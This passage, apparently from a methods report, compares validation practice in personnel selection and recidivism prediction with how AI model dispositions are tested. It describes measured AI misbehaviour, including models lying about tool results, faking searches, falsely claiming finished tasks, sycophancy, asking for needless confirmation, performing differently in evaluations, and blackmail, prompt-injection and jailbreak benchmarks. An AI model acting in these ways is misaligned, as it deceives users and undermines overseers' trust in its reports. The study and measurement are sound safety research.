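An employer who relies on a sample assumes that people will behave at work as they did in the test, while one who relies on a sign must assume both that the answers reveal a trait and that the trait governs behaviour at work. Wernimont and Campbell therefore urged employers to use samples where they could. The advantage may be fairly small in practice, since Sackett and colleagues report validities of 0.33 for work samples and 0.26 for situational judgment tests.

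Situational judgment tests describe real work but don't require the test-taker to do it. Someone who chooses to calm an angry customer, for example, doesn't have to do so while being shouted at. If Lievens and Motowidlo are right, the answer is a sign of what the person knows, even though the test looks like a sample of their work.

Whether a test of a language model is a sample or a sign depends on the job. If a company deploys a model to give personal advice, a scenario in which a user asks for advice is close to a sample, because writing the advice is the job. If an agent's job is to negotiate with suppliers, its answer about what it would do is only a sign. In the hypothetical bargaining test, the 100 games are samples, since the agent has an actual chance to break each agreement. Such samples cost much less to collect from software than from job applicants, so AI evaluators have less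 reason to settle for signs.

### Personality questionnaires and model behaviour

Several studies have compared models' statements with their behaviour. The studies' criteria were tasks or benchmarks the researchers ran themselves, not records of conduct in deployment.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a questionnaire on self-control and another on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, the researchers asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's contrary opinion attached. Other tasks measured social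 stereotyping and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Chance alone should make only about 5% of associations significant at the usual threshold, so the questionnaire scores are probably related to behaviour in some way, but nobody could have predicted the direction from research on people. A tester who assumed that a model with high self-control would take fewer risks would be wrong about as often as right.

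The larger models did somewhat better. GPT-4o showed 68% of the associations in the expected direction, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters showed 82%, the only result clearly better than chance. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to take on an agreeable personality. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. When instructed to be self-controlled, the models rated themselves higher on self-control, but the number of cards they turned over did not reliably change.

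Jung and colleagues found that models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters, and they found a similar problem with racism. They gave each model pairs of requests for neighbourhood recommendations that differed only in the user's race, and checked whether white users got suggestions for better-off areas. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but showed more bias in their recommendations. They suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or a place to live does not.

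The comparison with behaviour covered 16 of the 17 models, because one did not follow the task instructions well enough. With 16 cases, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The results show that nobody should rely on these questionnaires without further evidence, but they can't rule out the modest positive validity common in personnel selection.

### Situational judgment tests for AI models

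Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built a set of scenarios called STAR from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each questionnaire statement to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation to do so. They then used a language model to write scenarios in which a user must choose between following that advice and doing the opposite. Human reviewers removed unsuitable items, leaving 2,262 scenarios.

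In one scenario, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters who expressed a preference said to wait, but Grok 4's answer was to book.

The researchers asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements and to advise users in the scenarios. For this comparison they used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's tendency. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of the rating scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of the scenarios. A more serious problem is that a model's self-rating often did not predict how it ranked against other models in the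 scenarios, even though the statements and scenarios were closely matched.

The STAR scenarios are close to samples of an advice chatbot's work, but the test prompt limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action. Without that second requirement, most models frequently said that either option could be right. The test therefore measures which option a model favours when a user insists on one recommendation, and a company would learn less from it about ordinary conversations in which the model can hedge.

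Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results for situational judgment tests in *Measure what Matters*. They wrote scenarios about police work with six possible responses, each representing one of six personality traits. They gave the scenarios and a conventional personality questionnaire to models playing invented police officers. Across 500 of these personas, agreeableness in the scenarios correlated 0.70 with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.51 for self-rated agreeableness.

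Personas that chose more of the responses representing honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and modesty, did worse on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.44), which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This doesn't prove that the scale is invalid, because being sincere isn't the same as being factually correct. But anyone who used the scale to choose a truthful model, based on its name, would have been misled.

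These correlations compare personas, not models, and the main results come from one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They show that instructions which change a model's answers on one test also change its answers on another, but not whether the scenarios can distinguish a more agreeable model from a less agreeable one. The format also requires rejecting the responses for five traits to choose the response for the sixth, so a high score on one scale lowers the others.

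### Questions about a specific intention

Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict any particular act, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. Asking people about a specific intention predicts it better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore suspected that the earlier study had used the wrong questionnaire. They compared Big Five items, such as a self-rating of caution, with items about the task, such as a stated intention to turn over cards carefully in the game. They tested 11 models, again on laboratory tasks.

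Each correlation comes from about 54 runs of the same model with different random seeds, system prompts and settings for randomness. The correlation measures whether a model acts more cautiously in the runs where it states a more cautious intention. The table gives the averages across models. For honesty, the predictor was the model's stated attitude to the behaviour instead of its stated intention.

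| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour clearly better than the broad traits did. Excluding the bias task, the specific questions had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.40, which is close to what studies of people find. The best Big Five correlations for the same three tasks were 0.06 or 0.07. In the bias task, models gave more stereotyped answers when they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

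The result for sycophancy changed completely when the researchers asked the questions and ran the task in separate conversations instead of the same one. Models still answered the questions fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two set-ups, but their sycophancy in one set-up was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had been influencing the behaviour. In a shared conversation, a model that has written that it intends to resist pressure still has that statement in its context during the task.

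Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. For the large Qwen model that did best in the earlier study, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning personas made the self-reports steadier but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

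The figures from separate conversations are the relevant ones for deployment, because a deployed model won't usually have its questionnaire answers in view. But even these figures don't show a buyer which of two models is more cautious. A model whose caution rises and falls with its stated intentions could still be more reckless than a competitor that gives identical answers.

### Is a stated choice evidence of action?

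The case for relying on a model's stated choice has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The model has to give the same answer when asked again. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that repeated samples from the same model agreed on an action more than 90% of the time on average, even on scenarios that split people evenly. But many of the models Jung and colleagues tested changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Evaluators can easily check whether a model's answers are consistent by varying the format.

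The weakest premise is that the model's answer reflects what it does, and not only what it has learned is acceptable to say. Medical school candidates have a reason to describe ideal conduct as their own, and developers train models directly on how to answer questions about right and wrong. That training could change the models' answers much more than their conduct. In the persona experiments, instructions changed self-reports a lot and behaviour hardly at all, which shows that one can change without the other.

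Asking the question must not change the behaviour it is meant to predict, but the sycophancy result shows that it can. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the question and measuring the behaviour in separate conversations, though they should then expect lower correlations.

Finally, the described situation has to include whatever will drive behaviour in the real one. In Yost and colleagues' police scenarios, differences between scenarios accounted for about 39% of the variation in responses, and differences between personas for about 4%. An agent halfway through a negotiation has tools, instructions and a long exchange of messages, most of which a one-paragraph scenario leaves out. Studies without deployment records can't settle how far AI behaviour carries over between situations.

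A stated choice is therefore some evidence of how a model will act, for some behaviours in some models. The best supported case so far is honesty about confidence. This evidence isn't strong enough to replace a sample of behaviour. In the bargaining study, the tester could ask each of the 200 deployed agents, in a separate conversation, whether it would break an agreement for profit, then compare both the answers and the game scores with six months of logs. If the answers predicted broken agreements as well as the games did, the tester could drop the games and save the expense.

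## Recidivism instruments: discrimination and calibration

Most of the AI studies described so far compared one test with another. Criminologists and psychiatrists usually check recidivism instruments against police and court records of what people did after release. They also distinguish two kinds of accuracy, and an instrument can be good at one but bad at the other. Discrimination is how well scores rank people who reoffend above people who don't. Calibration is how closely predicted reoffending rates match actual rates.

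### Actuarial scoring and structured professional judgment

An actuarial instrument turns facts about a person into a risk estimate with a fixed formula. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), for example, is based on 618 violent offenders with mental disorders who were followed for about seven years on average after their discharge from a Canadian hospital. Each item's weight reflects how strongly it separated groups with high and low rates of new violence. The total score places a person in one of nine bins, and each bin's published probability of violence is the share of the Canadian offenders in that bin who were violent again.

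In structured professional judgment, a psychologist or psychiatrist works through a fixed list of risk factors and then decides whether the person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. The best-known list is the HCR-20, which has 20 factors, ten of them about the person's history. The assessor may give a factor great weight in one case and little in another. Because the result is a label, researchers can check whether people rated "high" reoffend more often than people rated "low", but they have no predicted rate to compare with the actual one.

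A 2012 meta-analysis by Fazel, Singh and colleagues, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, found no evidence that predictive accuracy depended on the type of instrument.

### Finding out who reoffended

Official records measure reoffending imperfectly. Arrest records capture more offences than conviction records do, but they include people who did nothing wrong. Conviction records include fewer such people but leave out every case that the police didn't solve or the prosecutor dropped.

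Some of the gaps are administrative. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues point out that most American studies could search only one state's records, so someone who moved away and offended elsewhere was counted as not having reoffended. Few researchers look beyond official records. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals, and only three used reports from the patients or people who knew them.

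Missing offences damage calibration more than discrimination. Suppose 40% of a group reoffend, but the records include only half of the reoffenders at every score level. An instrument that correctly predicts a 40% reoffending rate will seem to predict twice the actual rate, because the recorded rate is 20%. If its true AUC is 0.70, the observed AUC will be 0.65, because a quarter of the people counted as non-reoffenders did reoffend. The observed AUC can also be too high if parole officers watch high scorers more closely and so catch more of their offences.

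### AUC, correlation and base rates

The AUC measures discrimination. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that everyone who reoffended had scored higher than everyone who did not. Unlike a correlation, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so researchers can compare it across groups that reoffend at different rates.

It is possible to convert one into the other by assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width among those who reoffend and those who don't. Let d be the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Then

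d = √2 × z(AUC)

r = d / √(d² + 1 / (p(1 − p)))

Here p is the base rate, and z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion of cases equal to the AUC below it. For an AUC of 0.70, z is 0.524 and d is 0.74. The correlation is then 0.74 / √(0.55 + 4) = 0.35 at a base rate of 50%, and 0.74 / √(0.55 + 101) = 0.07 at a base rate of 1%.

The same quality of ranking can therefore produce a respectable correlation or one near zero. For example, an integrity test's correlation with dismissal for theft will be low if firms catch few thieves, even if those they catch scored clearly worse than other staff.

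Rare outcomes also cause a more practical problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 AI deployments will involve a serious breach of an agreement, and a test with an AUC of 0.70 flags the riskiest ones. The tester sets the cut-off so that the test leaves 80% of harmless cases unflagged (its specificity). With the same bell curves, the test then flags 46% of harmful cases (its sensitivity).

- Of the 100 deployments with a serious breach, the test flags 46.
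- Of the 9,900 without one, it flags 1,980.

Only 46 of the 2,026 flagged deployments (2.3%) will have a serious breach. This share is the positive predictive value. A flag more than doubles the estimated risk, from 1% to 2.3%, but about 98% of flags are false alarms. The table shows how the correlation and the positive predictive value change with the base rate while the AUC stays at 0.70 and specificity at 80%.

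| Base rate | Correlation | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 2% |

### Measures of calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is the expected/observed ratio, which is the number of people the instrument predicted would reoffend divided by the number who did. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 2 means the instrument predicted twice as many reoffenders as there were. The ratio can hide errors that cancel out. If an instrument predicts that 10% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size will reoffend, and 30% of each group does, the ratio is still 1.

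The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. For a prediction of 0.30, the squared difference is 0.49 if the person reoffends and 0.09 if not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, but it depends heavily on the base rate. Predicting the base rate p for everyone gives a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the group reoffends and about 0.01 when 1% does, so a Brier score means little without this comparison.

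### What the reviews found

The 2012 meta-analysis covered nine widely used instruments and 24,847 people in 13 countries. Over about four years, 24% of these people offended. The median AUC was 0.72 for the instruments that predict violence. Instruments for general offending did worse. At the base rates in these studies, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. The observed correlation between integrity tests and job performance is lower, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25.

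Fazel and colleagues treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction of violence. The instruments identified 92% of the people who became violent but also flagged 64% of those who did not. A median of 41% of the people flagged were violent, compared with a median base rate of 32%, so a flag was only slightly informative. A low-risk rating was more informative, as 91% of the people who received one were not violent, compared with 68% of everyone. The researchers concluded that the instruments identify low-risk people well but should not be the sole basis for detaining anyone.

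The 2022 review of sentencing tools, which covered 36 studies with nearly 600,000 participants, was less favourable. In the 16 studies with more than 500 people and no involvement by the tool's developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The most studied instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration. Both concerned the Static-99, an instrument for predicting sexual reoffending. In a study of 17,455 men, the expected/observed ratio was 1.90, so the instrument predicted almost twice as many rearrests as occurred. In a study of 475 men in California, the ratio was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96.

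Ogonah and colleagues found much the same in secure hospitals, in a review of 50 studies covering 36 instruments and 10,460 patients. Average AUCs for violent reoffending were 0.64 for the Static-99, 0.69 for both the VRAG and the HCR-20, and 0.72 for the HCR-20's ten historical items alone. One of the 50 studies reported calibration.

Across the 2022 and 2023 reviews, 83 of 86 studies gave no evidence on whether the predicted rates were right. This matters because courts and hospitals act on absolute risk. A judge deciding whether to release someone needs to know whether "high risk" means a 30% or a 70% chance of violence, and Fazel and colleagues point out that an AUC does not show which.

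### The VRAG in Zurich

Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, measured discrimination and calibration in the same people. They began with all 465 offenders under justice-system supervision in the Swiss canton of Zurich in August 2000. To match the original Canadian study, they kept only men who had returned to the community and whom they could follow for seven years. After excluding those who died, were deported or had too much missing information, they had 206 men. Two psychologists who did not know the outcomes scored the VRAG from the men's files.

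Over the seven years, 37 men (18%) had a new charge or conviction for violence. The AUC was 0.72, which is typical for the instrument. The table compares the published probabilities with the observed rates. Nobody in Zurich scored low enough for bin 1.

| VRAG bin | Men in Zurich | Published probability | Rate in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 22 | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 41 | 17% | 10% |
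| 5 | 41 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 43 | 44% | 19% |
| 7 | 34 | 55% | 32% |
| 8 | 8 | 76% | 50% |
| 9 | 7 | 100% | 43% |

Reoffending generally rises with the bin number, so the ranking works. But the published probabilities imply about 75 reoffenders, twice as many as observed (an expected/observed ratio of 2.0). In five bins, the published probability exceeded the observed rate by more than chance could plausibly explain. A court that relied on the published figures would have put the risk of a man in bin 7 at 55%, but about a third of the men in that bin reoffended.

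Rossegger and colleagues describe the VRAG's Brier score of 0.18 as good overall performance, which seems too generous. Predicting 18% for every man would have scored 0.15, and predicting the Canadian average of 31% for every man would have scored 0.16, so either would have been more accurate than taking the VRAG's probabilities literally.

The scores still contained useful information. Halving every published probability would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.13 and left the AUC unchanged. That correction is based on the Zurich results, so it would probably work less well for new offenders, but it shows that local data can fix poor calibration much more easily than poor discrimination.

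Part of the gap may come from record-keeping. Swiss criminal records list a charge only while the investigation is open, so charges that don't lead to a conviction disappear. The Canadian researchers counted charges as well as convictions, so some people recorded as non-reoffenders in Zurich might have counted as reoffenders in Canada.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk instrument used in American courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white had received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black defendants.

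Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. About 60% of the defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested, whether they were Black or white. Both sides' figures were correct. Black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate than white defendants (51% compared with 39%), and an imperfect instrument can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ.

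Suppose an instrument labels people "high" or "low" and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of people labeled "high" reoffend, and 20% of people labeled "low" do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| "High" label | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| "Low" label | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
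| Non-reoffenders with the "high" label | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with the "low" label | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Group A has a higher base rate of reoffending than group B, so a calibrated instrument has to label more of group A's members "high", and many of them will not reoffend. A stricter cut-off for group A could reduce its false alarms, but "high" would then mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

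The proof doesn't settle which kind of fairness courts should prefer or whether the base rates were measured fairly. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the scores could be well calibrated for arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If agents told to win by any means break more agreements than agents told to protect a supplier relationship, a calibrated test will wrongly flag a larger share of the agents that keep their agreements in the first group than in the second.

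### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

Developers usually test for misbehaviour with prompts designed to provoke it, so there is no reason to expect the failure rate on the test to match the rate in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models all succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Used as forecasts, those evaluations would have overestimated how often the models fail in real situations.

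*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) comes much closer to the recidivism research, because it compares forecasts with recorded conduct after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A third model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its actual conversations.

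The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. Eleven of the 20 categories concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, before release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 design is nearly predictive, and it protects against hindsight better than most validation studies of people do.

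The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
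| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted a threefold rise that nobody could have found by looking at the previous model's rate. The forecast for fake searches, which the paper calls "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low.

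The GPT-5.4 forecasts for harmful content were also somewhat too low overall. Across the 11 categories, they totaled 222 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 observed, an expected/observed ratio of 0.71. This error is smaller than the VRAG's in Zurich, but an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

### Comparing the forecasts with simpler methods

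Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which reuse conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

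Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the simulation was right in five cases where the evaluations were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five involved extremist content. No model had produced a violation on any of the extremism prompts, so the evaluations couldn't rank the models and predicted no change each time. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation's advantage was narrower, with 20 correct predictions to the evaluations' 16.

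The other comparison assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as in the last release. This assumption requires no extra work, and the simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its forecasts for made-up facts and calculator hacking were much less accurate than the previous rates, and these large errors cancelled out its success in forecasting lying about tools.

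Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes are the most important ones to predict, as OpenAI argues, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, and a forecast of "no change" will inevitably do badly in categories selected because they changed. The fairer conclusion is that the simulation can detect some large changes but adds errors where little has changed.

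Those errors may be fixable. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own real conversations, so any difference from its actual rate had to come from the simulation and not from changes in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it added, the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. Tools are a harder problem, because a simulated web search may not return what a real one would.

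To address this for coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to past tool results and a copy of the code. A model asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, shown one of each, picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's methods.

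### Why the correlation of 0.91 is not a validity coefficient

Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation compares different kinds of conduct, mostly within the same model. It is not directly comparable to validity coefficients in personnel selection, where 0.30 is respectable, because a coefficient for an integrity test compares different people on one kind of conduct.

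Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's conversations, made-up facts were about 70 times as common as extremist content. Any forecast that puts common behaviours high and rare ones low will correlate strongly with the outcome, even if it contains no new information about the model. A similar forecast for employees would be that they will arrive late more often than they steal, and steal more often than they commit arson. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

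A stricter check compares the forecast change in each behaviour with the actual change. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.39 on the same scale, or 0.73 excluding calculator hacking. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the two changes are calculated from the same measurement of GPT-5.2, so any error in it shifts them in the same direction.

Calculating a true validity coefficient would require measuring a single behaviour, such as lying about tools, across many models or deployments to see whether the models that lied more in simulation also lied more in use. Four releases from one company are too few. The study's closest result to such a coefficient comes from a test that used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private conversations. In that test, the simulation correctly identified which of two models would misbehave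 less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is much closer to the accuracy of recidivism instruments than one would expect from the figure of 0.91.

The criterion also has a weakness, because the same model graded the simulated and real replies, which can inflate the agreement between them. Low base rates make this a serious concern. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The grader will then produce about two false alarms for every real case, and the simulated and real rates will both mostly reflect its errors. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but note that these may be imperfect.

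OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, so developers still have to look for it with prompts designed to provoke it.

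## What a disposition test adds to a measure of general ability

OpenAI's simulation forecast many kinds of misbehaviour accurately, but overall it did no better than repeating the previous release's rates. Personnel psychologists also compare a new test with existing information. They measure its incremental validity, which is the accuracy it adds to what other measures already predict. The usual baseline for people is a cognitive ability test. For AI models, it is a score on capability benchmarks, which developers nearly always have before they run a disposition test.

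### Combining two predictors

Let r₁ be the validity of the ability measure, r₂ the validity of the disposition test, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two. If R is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of both scores, then

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The incremental validity of the disposition test is R − r₁.

If an ability test and an integrity test each have a validity of 0.31 (the corrected figure for both in the 2022 revision) and are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to R² = 0.31² + 0.31² = 0.192. Their combined validity, R, is then 0.44, which is 0.13 higher than that of the ability test alone.

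Suppose a capability score has a validity of 0.60 for predicting how well AI agents keep agreements. A disposition score has a validity of 0.45 for the same outcome, which would be excellent in personnel selection, but it correlates 0.70 with the capability score.

R² = (0.60² + 0.45² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.362

R is then 0.601, so the disposition score adds about 0.001 to the 0.60 from capability alone. Any score that correlates 0.70 with capability, and has no other connection with the criterion, will correlate 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 with the criterion. The capability score therefore already accounts for nearly all of the disposition score's 0.45 correlation. If the disposition score were uncorrelated with capability, R would be 0.75.

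### Why ability became the baseline for people

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, measured how much each of 18 other selection methods added to an ability test. They argued that ability should be the baseline because, of the methods that can be used for any job, ability tests were the most valid and the cheapest. Thousands of studies supported ability tests, compared with 89 for structured interviews. Ability was also the best predictor of how much people learn in training, and psychologists had a better theory of what ability tests measure than of what interviews measure.

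Integrity tests added the most validity to a test of general ability. They had a validity of 0.41 and no correlation with ability, so using both tests raised validity from 0.51 to 0.65, a gain of 27%. Work samples were more valid on their own (0.54) but added slightly less, because people with high ability tend to do well on them. Biographical questionnaires had a validity of 0.35 but added only 0.01, while conscientiousness tests had a validity of 0.31 and added 0.09.

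These gains depend on a validity of 0.51 for ability tests, which the 2022 revision lowered to 0.31. With the lower figure, adding an integrity test to an ability test raises validity by 0.13 instead of 0.14, but adding an ability test to an integrity test raises it by 0.13 instead of 0.24. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that found a validity of 0.23 for ability tests. With that figure, adding an ability test to an integrity test would raise validity by only 0.08.

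Sackett and colleagues then combined six methods: ability tests, biographical questionnaires, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests. With the old validities, dropping ability tests cut the validity of the combination from 0.66 to 0.46. With the new ones, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The new validities also raised the best weight for integrity tests from 0.16 to 0.28 and lowered the weight for ability tests from 0.40 to 0.23. Situational judgment tests got a small negative weight in both versions, despite a validity of 0.26 on their own. The other five methods probably cover most of what these tests predict, so small errors in the pooled correlations can turn the weight negative even if good judgment doesn't harm performance.

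In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the same six methods. They found that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces the disadvantage to Black applicants. Kulikowski considers it premature to downgrade ability, because the new estimate does not account for job complexity. This is a reasonable objection to relying on one average, since Schmidt and Hunter reported validities for ability from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. However, those figures come from the data whose corrections are in dispute.

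### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In AI research, concern about incremental validity began with benchmarks that seemed to measure safety but mostly measured capability. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. On these benchmarks, a more capable model usually scores better even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

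A test of a disposition can end up measuring general ability, as BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

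### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined what agent-safety benchmarks predict beyond capability. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered most of the models:

- In R-Judge, the model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe.
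- In InjecAgent, the model works as an agent and meets malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- In AgentHarm, the agent receives harmful tasks with several steps, and its safety score falls as it completes more of them.

The measure of capability was the average of standardised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues call this a static-knowledge composite because neither test involves planning or using tools.

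They compared the scores with three outcomes from other tests. The first was success on 40 simulated retail customer service tasks. The second was how often the model avoided blackmail or leaking documents in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published "jailbreak" prompts designed to get around safety training.

To adjust for capability, the researchers ranked the models on every measure and used the capability ranking to predict the other rankings. They then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted rankings. A positive adjusted correlation means that models that look safer on the benchmark than their capability predicts also tend to do better on the outcome than it predicts.

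| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite (not adjusted) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records labelled safe | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
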